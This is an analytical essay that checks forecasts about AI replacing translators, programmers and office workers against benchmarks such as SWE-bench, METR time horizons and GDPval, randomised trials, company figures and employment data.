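Routine work, such as product listings, support pages and internal email, is the most exposed to machine translation, because the customer mainly wants to be understood and mistakes do little harm. Google and Microsoft tested their systems on news and encyclopedia sentences, which are closer to this kind of text than to a contract or a novel.

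Mistakes are much more serious in legal and medical translation, where a wrong clause can lose a lawsuit and a wrong dose can injure a patient. *Not lost in translation*, an OECD working paper on the demand for language professionals between 2015 and 2019, treats the persistently low accuracy of machine translation as a threat in its own right. Courts and immigration offices commonly require a named person to certify a translation. This resembles the rule that a radiologist must sign each report, but it protects translators less well, because a person can take responsibility for a translation by correcting and certifying a machine's draft, which takes fewer hours than translating the text from scratch.

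Readers of a literary translation pay for the prose itself, and the translator has to keep voices and allusions consistent over hundreds of pages. In Läubli and colleagues' test, professionals preferred the human version most strongly when they judged the English of whole articles. That suggests novels would be even harder for such a system, though news articles are weak evidence about novels. Researchers in Grace's survey did not expect AI to write a bestselling book until 2049, 25 years after their date for translation.

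It is hard to measure how much these differences have protected anyone, because American job statistics group all translators of written text with interpreters, who translate speech, in one occupation. A fall of almost 20% in that occupation's share of employment could therefore combine a much larger loss of routine work with little change in courts and hospitals.

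## Forecasts that AI would write nearly all code

Hinton knew little about a radiologist's day, but Dario Amodei employs programmers and can watch their work change. He runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. On 10 March 2025 he described a world where AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He added that in twelve months, by March 2026, "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code". The word "may" made the second forecast much weaker than the first.

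In the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, settle the overall design, fit new code to other people's and judge whether the result was secure. While those tasks remained, he expected AI to make programmers more productive. Eventually, he said, "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems". He didn't say when AI would be able to do a programmer's whole job, though he did give a date for the task of writing code.

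### SWE-bench

In that answer, Amodei relied on what Anthropic was seeing in its own work and on years of steady improvement in language models, and he named no benchmark. The best-known public evidence for the same trend was SWE-bench, which gives a model a real open-source codebase and bug report. The model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index recorded a gain of 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench in one year.

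SWE-bench is closer to real work than ImageNet was, but its tasks start after somebody has found and described the bug, and end when the tests pass. Its scores also turned out to be unreliable, with some too high and others too low. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which models identified the faulty file from the bug report alone far more often in the benchmark's codebases than in others, which suggests that the models had memorised the benchmark's codebases. The same research estimated that leaked solutions and weak tests inflated scores severalfold.

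Other tests were too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people had checked (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers might score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September the research institute Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

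These faults make SWE-bench a poor measure of the models' ability in early 2025, but they did not make the forecast wildly wrong. Programming suits AI for reasons that don't depend on any benchmark. A computer can check much of the work, so developers can train models on it at scale. A codebase also records most of what a new employee would take months to learn, as Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in an early 2026 interview with Amodei.

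### Whose code, and how to count it

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The reading most favourable to his forecast is that he meant Anthropic's, but even then its accuracy depends on what counts as code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside analysis from October 2025, estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams, and probably nearer 90% than 50% across the whole company if one counted every useful script, including those run once and thrown away.

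By then Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, though "not uniformly". Redwood Research objected to Amodei's "absolutely true" statement and expected the forecast to come true between 9 and 15 months after he made it.

That estimate has held up well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged in May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. The 80% is Anthropic's own figure, but it is probably a little low. The company cannot trace all of Claude's code, and the remainder includes code generated by other software. Anthropic's leaders put the share at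 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments.

Evidence for the industry as a whole is thin. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. They ran it on more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the site where most of the world's software is built, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. They had already published that figure in June 2025, so it shows how far the industry then was from having AI write nearly all code, but not how much AI was writing by September.

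| Whose code | Latest share written by AI | Date | The 90% forecast for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic, merged lines | About 90% | October 2025 | True, or about a month late |
| All of Anthropic, merged lines | More than 80% | May 2026 | Late by months |
| A mid-sized software company, merged and unmerged changes | About 90% | April 2026 | Up to seven months late |
| Google, new code (company's figure) | 75% | April 2026 | Missed |
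| US programmers on GitHub, Python functions | 29% | June 2025 | Almost certainly missed |

Commit counts on GitHub suggest that the share of code written by AI has grown a lot since then. Anthropic notes that GitHub received roughly a billion commits in 2025, or about 19 million a week, and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. If people were still making as many commits by hand as in 2025, those commits would be about 7% of the new total. However, the two counts may not cover the same things, and automated accounts and throwaway projects probably explain much of the growth.

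The forecast for March 2026 came true for some individuals. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. Cherny builds the tool, so he is not a typical engineer. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisits Amodei's forecast, which the blogger had saved for a year, expecting to laugh at it, and concludes that Amodei was wrong only in being "too facile".

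In the 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the 90% had happened "at least at some places" but was "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had heard him say companies would not need 90% of their software engineers. He then set out a series of milestones, each harder than the one before:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines.
2. AI writes all of them.
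3. AI does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
4. AI does all of today's tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

This defence is fair about jobs, because his original answer listed the work that programmers would still do. He believes the fifth milestone will come but gave no date. He predicted that AI would do programming work from start to finish within one or two years, so that forecast is open until early 2028.

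On the interpretations closest to what he could observe, his forecast about writing code came true months late, while driverless taxis were years late. The share of lines written by AI is a poor guide to whether programmers will lose their jobs. For example, a programmer who writes 100 lines a day by hand might start asking AI for another 900 lines of charts and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI would then write 90% of the code, but the programmer would still write 100 lines a day by hand.

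### METR's trial

When Amodei spoke in March 2025, METR, a research institute that measures what AI systems can do, was running a randomised trial of AI tools on experienced open-source developers. Lobentanzer (2026) summarises the results in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks in codebases they knew well, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

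Because the trial had so few developers, the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%. In an earlier trial, by contrast, freelancers using GitHub's Copilot assistant finished a small web server 56% faster. The server was a self-contained exercise, whereas METR's developers already knew their large codebases well and had to check that the AI's changes fitted. METR's trial is good evidence that a developer's sense of being faster is unreliable, which matters because many claims about AI's effect on programming are based on that sense.

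METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some people declined to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

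METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. That is plausible, since the tools had improved and people had learned to use them, but the evidence is mostly developers' own accounts. METR has since surveyed developers about the value of their work separately from its speed, which is sensible because someone can write a little-used tool twenty times faster and gain very little.

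### From code to released software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared codebase. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

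They compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This removes effects common to everyone, such as a busy season. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.5 times the old level under the strictest comparison. The company as a whole approached its target in the tenth month.

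Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were larger, so people were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was concentrated in newer code and barely present in the oldest. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so He and colleagues do not claim to know the exact size of the effect. They also think the gain at this company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, is roughly the most that others can expect.

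Turning a merged pull request into a product that people use takes further work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types, by 140% once agents that work alongside the programmer were added, and by 180% with agents that work alone. The table combines the paper's results as LeadDev and MIT Sloan report them.

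| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20% or 30% |

MIT Sloan's September article puts the increase in releases at 30%, while LeadDev and Quartz (2026) put it at 20%. The figures may come from different versions of the paper or different comparisons within it. By either figure, most of the extra code had not led to extra releases. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

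They explain this by treating AI and human effort as complements, like a recipe that needs both flour and eggs. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other, is 0.25, where 0 would mean not at all. A simple version of such a model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, makes output

*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the work AI speeds up, *H* is the human part, and both start at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8, the 180% increase in commits, gives an output of about 1.24. Raising *A* without limit gives only 1.26. If the estimate is right, better code-writing alone will add very little more, and further gains have to come from speeding up or automating the human part.

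Counting releases may understate the benefit, since a release can contain more improvements than it used to. As an example of useful extra code, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have done it.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the real gain at about 2.5 times. He used a standard economic model in which total output rises by a factor of *M*^*β* when coding takes up a share *β* of a researcher's time and code output rises by a factor of *M*. With *β* at one half, that gives √8, or about 2.8, which he lowered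 partly because AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers had written between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and his estimate is hard to reconcile with Demirer's. With an elasticity as low as 0.3, an eightfold rise in code would require researchers to code about 114 times faster while spending only 3.5% of their time on coding. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that the elasticity at Anthropic must be higher, though he also takes seriously the possibility that many of the extra lines are worth very little. Early in 2026, Amodei estimated a speed-up of 15% to 20%, much lower than Kwa's estimate, but he seems to have meant the company's overall progress, which also depends on computing power.

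### Review, testing and responsibility

Code review was the clearest bottleneck at one company that doubled its pull requests. A study of the company found that each reviewer's load also doubled. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck at its own company too.

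Two studies examined how open-source projects review code written with or by AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but for four of the five agents, they also drew more comments. The studies covered different kinds of contribution, and a pull request may merge quickly because it is small and clear or because nobody reviewed it carefully.

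The lighter review has not done obvious damage so far. At He's company, engineers did not reverse changes at a higher rate or make more later fixes. But those measures only reflect faults that someone notices within months, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Lobentanzer cites an analysis that flagged security issues in 32.8% of Python snippets written by Copilot. Machines can also do part of the checking. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

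Software can run thousands of tests in minutes, but a person has to know what the program should do. If the same model writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both. Faster coding also doesn't help a company choose what to build. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, and that Claude still has large gaps in judgement about which goals to choose. Total app use has stayed flat, which suggests that customers' attention is scarce too.

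Someone also has to be responsible for faults in software. When a payment system fails, the customer wants the supplier to fix it and perhaps pay for the loss, so the supplier needs an engineer who understands the code well enough to fix it. But most software, unlike an American X-ray report, doesn't need a licensed person's signature, so a company can drop human review whenever it accepts the risk. This helps explain why AI-written code spread so quickly. It also means that how far the need for accountability protects programmers' jobs depends largely on their employers.

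### Programmers' employment

Young workers show the clearest change in employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from payroll records that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of more experienced people in the occupations most exposed to AI held steady or grew. The August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, which include occupations besides programming, 19% below that of their peers.

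One explanation is that AI does the simple, well-specified tasks that companies used to give beginners. Employers might also prefer experienced staff because they benefit more from AI. In data from Daniotti et al., senior programmers got nearly all the gains, and early-career programmers had no measurable gain. But a separate study by He et al. found similar gains at every level of seniority, so the pattern may depend on the company or on how good the tools have become.

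The main rival explanation for the fall in young developers' employment is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. The timing supports this for the early part of the fall. Claude was writing only a few per cent of the code at Anthropic until February 2025, more than two years after young developers' employment peaked. Chatbots were already helping programmers by then, but probably not enough to eliminate a fifth of the youngest programmers' jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firms, which rules out a shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally, but the fall could still reflect a downturn, when firms usually keep experienced people and stop recruiting.

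Employers may also hire less because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case forecasts like Amodei's could reduce employment before the technology does. Nobody has separated these causes convincingly. AI's share of the effect is probably larger for 2026 than for 2023, because the tools now do far more.

The output studies give a rough idea of how many jobs are at stake so far. If AI lets the same people release 30% more software and customers want no more than before, employers need

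1 − 1 / 1.3 ≈ 23%

fewer people. If customers want 30% more, employers need just as many. Amodei himself said in late 2025 that when Claude writes 90% of the code "you need just as many software engineers", according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*, because they move to the hardest tenth or supervise the models. That is consistent with the lack of widespread job losses, but it holds only while the human part of the work remains.

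## Forecasts that AI agents would take over office work

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. Given a goal, it chooses an action, such as opening a spreadsheet or sending an email. It then reads the result and chooses the next action, until it judges that the job is finished. A chatbot only gives an answer and leaves the person to act on it. Some definitions of an agent include the claim that a forecast has to establish, that agents can do human work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes an agent as AI that "can do the work of humans", only instantly and far more cheaply.

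Programmers were the first to hand whole tasks to AI agents. From early 2025, leaders of AI companies forecast a similar change for office workers in general.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Window | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The first agents "may" join the workforce and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Closed; about half right |
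| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% (paraphrase) | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |
| February 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" | February to August 2027 | Open |

### The wording of the forecasts

Altman made the most cautious forecast. Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that "we may see" the first agents join the workforce that year. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year* (2025) reported this as a prediction that they "will". A statement that something may happen cannot, strictly, turn out false. If he meant that it was likely, he was about half right. Companies were using agents before the end of 2025, mainly for programming. But Altman also expected agents to "materially change the output of companies", and there was little sign of that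 outside software.

Axios paraphrased Amodei's forecast instead of quoting it, so its details are uncertain. The window of one to five years comes after both the lost jobs and the unemployment rate in the sentence, and may or may not cover both. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* applies the window to the jobs. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026), Amodei forecast in January 2026 that AI would take half of these jobs within five years, which would move the end of the window to January 2031. A fair test of the earlier forecast uses its original deadline, as with Musk's forecasts about cars.

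The forecast about unemployment is easier to check. The American rate was 4.2% in June 2026. With a labour force of roughly 170 million, a rise to 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work by May 2030. The financial crisis of 2008 caused a rise of about that size in two and a half years, but no technology has ever done so.

Amodei has also changed his emphasis several times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that in May 2026 he described automation as multiplying output. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, the remaining 10% "expands to be 100% of what people do". A month later he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both statements can be true at different stages, with people moving to the remaining 10% until AI can do that too, but only the second is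 consistent with his original forecast.

Suleyman gave a narrower window than Amodei. He told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". He said most of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be fully automated within 12 to 18 months. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported this under a headline about "all white-collar work", although Suleyman had said "most" and referred to tasks.

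He has since weakened the forecast a good deal. By June he no longer expected AI to take over office jobs within the 18 months, according to *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026). Mynavi News reports that he explained he had meant tasks, not jobs, and that AI would let people finish their work faster. He did refer to tasks in February, but he said they would be "fully automated", which is inconsistent with people using AI to finish them faster.

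In October 2026 Suleyman shared an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will automate only about 5% of work within ten years. Acemoglu had reasoned that AI could do about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that employers would find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of that:

0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05.

Mynavi News notes that the two forecasts need not conflict, since one is about what AI can do and the other is about what companies will use it for. But "will be fully automated" suggests a prediction about use as well as ability. Acemoglu's figure is also about two years old, and the 20% depends on what AI can do, which has changed considerably since. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) criticises such forecasts for underestimating what other people's jobs involve. Hinton later made a similar criticism of his own forecast about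 radiologists.

### Extrapolating from programmers

None of the three forecasters named a test of office work. As an example of a change already under way, Suleyman said that software engineers were using AI for the vast majority of their code. Amodei spoke to Axios days after releasing a model that could program at a nearly human level. Altman referred to new models capable of complex reasoning. Programming was the work they could see changing in their own companies, and it suits AI unusually well.

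Benchmarks also cover the economy unevenly, so an insider who follows their scores learns a lot about a small part of it. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, cite a finding that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes into topics such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of American jobs.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of agents, METR's time horizon, is also based mostly on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do most of them and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which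 the curve passes through 50%. It measures task difficulty, and an agent may finish a "two-hour" task in much less than two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to a fifth. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours.

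Twelve hours is more than a working day, but it is the length at which the agent fails half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success depends on length. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of going irreparably wrong in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. If *h* is the 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

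0.5^(*t*/*h*).

Ord calls *h* a half-life because radioactive atoms decay in the same way. This pattern explains why a two-day task is harder than two one-day tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that this happens because a long task consists of many steps, all of which must succeed, and agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

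Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *p* gives

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5).

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 80% reliable on tasks of up to 3.9 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of up to 10 minutes. It would have about a 10% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

### Reliability below the half-life

METR's measurements show success falling faster with task length than the formula predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, for which the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. The formula gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27.

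Ord later gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second parameter, *k*, so that the chance of success becomes

0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is the original formula. If *k* is less than 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for all the models and about 0.37 for people. The table applies both versions to a 12-hour horizon.

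| Success rate needed | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

For long tasks, the correction raises the agent's chance of success, from 10% to 24% for 40 hours of work. A person with the same 12-hour horizon would have a chance of about 34%. The corrected formula still overestimates Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, giving 44 minutes when the measured figure is 27, and Ord says he is puzzled by that model.

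The bottom row of the table is little more than a guess. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, or around 12 minutes instead of 37 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. So nobody knows how long a task can be before agents drop below the reliability that much paid work requires.

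An agent's failure rate would fall over the course of a task if it could do some tasks every time and others never, because an agent that has worked for an hour without going wrong is probably on a task it can do. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completes could hand those over now.

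In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that a weaker AI system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because a person has to review everything the unpredictable system does. They propose measuring systems on 18 basic capabilities, such as memory and planning, and asking employees how much each matters in their work. They surveyed 410 employees, but the resulting scores only compare tasks with each other and do not show whether a system is good enough for any of them.

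### What METR warns about

METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon could not automate every job:

- The people it timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and an experienced employee who knows the project could often do the same work much faster.
- Horizons differ greatly from one field to another, and METR expects those for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.
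- Its tasks are clean, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score.

METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons were also growing exponentially in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but from different levels. These results support the insiders' view of the direction of progress, but they don't give a single date when agents will be ready for every kind of office work.

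The measurements have also become less precise as agents have improved. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Forecasters who extend the curve to tasks of a week or a month are now extrapolating from the values METR considers least reliable.

Unreliable agents can still save a great deal of labour if checking their work is cheap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report takes a person four hours, that an agent gets it right 80% of the time, and that checking takes half an hour. If the person redoes the failures, the average time per report is

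0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.3 hours,

about a third of what it was. If checking takes two hours, perhaps because the errors are hidden in the figures, the average is 2.8 hours. The first case would let an employer produce the same number of reports with a third of the staff, although a person still checks every one. Low reliability therefore keeps some people in the process without protecting all of their jobs, much as with translators who correct machine drafts.

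An employer who wants to skip the check needs a much higher success rate, which agents will reach later. With a seven-month doubling time and a constant failure rate, Ord calculates that agents become 80% reliable on tasks of a given length about a year after they reach 50%, and 99% reliable about four years after. A four-month doubling time would shorten these delays to about six months and two years. With the same four-month doubling time but *k* at 0.6, the delay for 99% would be nearly three and a half years. If full automation means 99% reliability on tasks of a few hours, Suleyman's window looks too short even with the faster doubling time.

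### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests from late 2025 used real professional work, and their results differed widely. OpenAI built the first, GDPval, from tasks supplied by people working in 44 occupations. According to Wan and colleagues, OpenAI chose the mainly desk-based occupations with the largest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. Each occupation has 30 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a financial spreadsheet. An average task takes an experienced person about seven hours.

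Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In OpenAI's first results, from September 2025, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by researchers at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and small games. The projects had taken the freelancers about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

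Task length explains some of the gap. Under the half-life formula, an agent that succeeds on half of all seven-hour tasks would succeed on about 6% of 29-hour tasks. But half of the freelance projects took less than 11.5 hours, and for those the formula gives a success rate of at least 32%. The rate for the whole collection should have been at least 16%, so something other than length also lowered the agents' success rate.

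The results probably differ partly because the work differs. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can write and reread. Many freelance projects need video, sound or three-dimensional models, and agents often delivered damaged files or left parts out, apparently without detecting the errors. The scoring also differs. A model can win a GDPval comparison because the human expert's work was mediocre, and the published figures count ties in the model's favour. The human work on the freelance projects had already satisfied a client, which is a higher standard.

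GDPval's tasks are closer to an accountant's or a lawyer's work than the Remote Labor Index's are, but they supply everything the model needs at the start. In an office, someone first has to find the right files, ask a colleague what the client wants and notice that last year's figures are wrong. GDPval also covers less than 5% of American occupations, though they are large ones. The Remote Labor Index includes more of a complete project, but some of its projects, such as animations, are work that few office workers do. Its 2.5% score is also more than a year old. GPT-5, one of the leading models in autumn 2025, had a time horizon of just over two hours, so the score is evidence about the agents of 2025 and only weak evidence about what those of late 2026 can do.

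Wan and colleagues tried to cover all 1,016 occupations in the American government's catalogue. They had a language model simulate workers doing their tasks with a chatbot, and estimated how much time each step would save. They concluded that current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations. Because the estimate relies on simulated work, it is much weaker evidence than a timed experiment. They also caution that such savings would not necessarily raise productivity or eliminate jobs.

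### Use by companies

For 79% of the tasks where they predicted large savings, people were hardly using Claude. Apart from physical work and other inherent limits of a chatbot, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. A hospital clerk may not be allowed to paste a patient's record into a chatbot, and an agent may have no way to connect to an insurer's claims program. These integration limits resemble those in radiology, although an office usually needs only its own management's permission to remove them.

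In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, it would take more than four and a half years to reach a majority. Adoption may speed up, and because most firms are small, the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher. But a firm counts as a user even if it only drafts advertisements with a chatbot. For actual use to match Suleyman's forecast, most firms would have to go from little or no AI to automating nearly all their computer work by August 2027.

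Large companies are further ahead in using agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. This lack of growth counts against the idea that companies only had to switch agents on, but it does not show that agents are useless, because a company can take a year or more to reorganise its work around a new tool. Mynavi News cites a Google survey in which the rate of AI use among people in ordinary occupations was 21%, and less than 10% of tasks were fully automated.

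Prunty and colleagues report that business leaders often rank reliability above cost as a barrier to adoption, and that it was also the top concern in Anthropic's survey of 81,000 users. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

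Klarna reversed its attempt to do without people for difficult cases, but it kept its AI assistant for routine questions. By late 2025 it estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents. That estimate may be too high, since a chat can end without a complaint even when the problem wasn't solved. People often cite Klarna as proof that replacement failed, but handling only the difficult cases may well take fewer people, so the reversal is weak evidence against Hinton's forecast about call centres.

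### Young workers and the unemployment figures

The strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns people at the start of their careers. The Stanford payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found the fall among young programmers, also found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds across the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, while employment held up where they use it to assist them.

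The August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%. Even if AI caused all of it, that is less than two-fifths of Amodei's figure of one half, and it applies only to the most exposed occupations. Critics offer cutbacks after the pandemic as a rival explanation. Their case is especially strong against blaming office agents, which barely existed before 2025 and so cannot have caused the early part of the decline.

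Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a less alarming account in July 2026. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory concluded that AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market. Unemployment had risen no faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. McCrory found no occupation in which people used Claude for every task. Users with more expertise succeeded more often and recovered better from Claude's mistakes. He does not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027.

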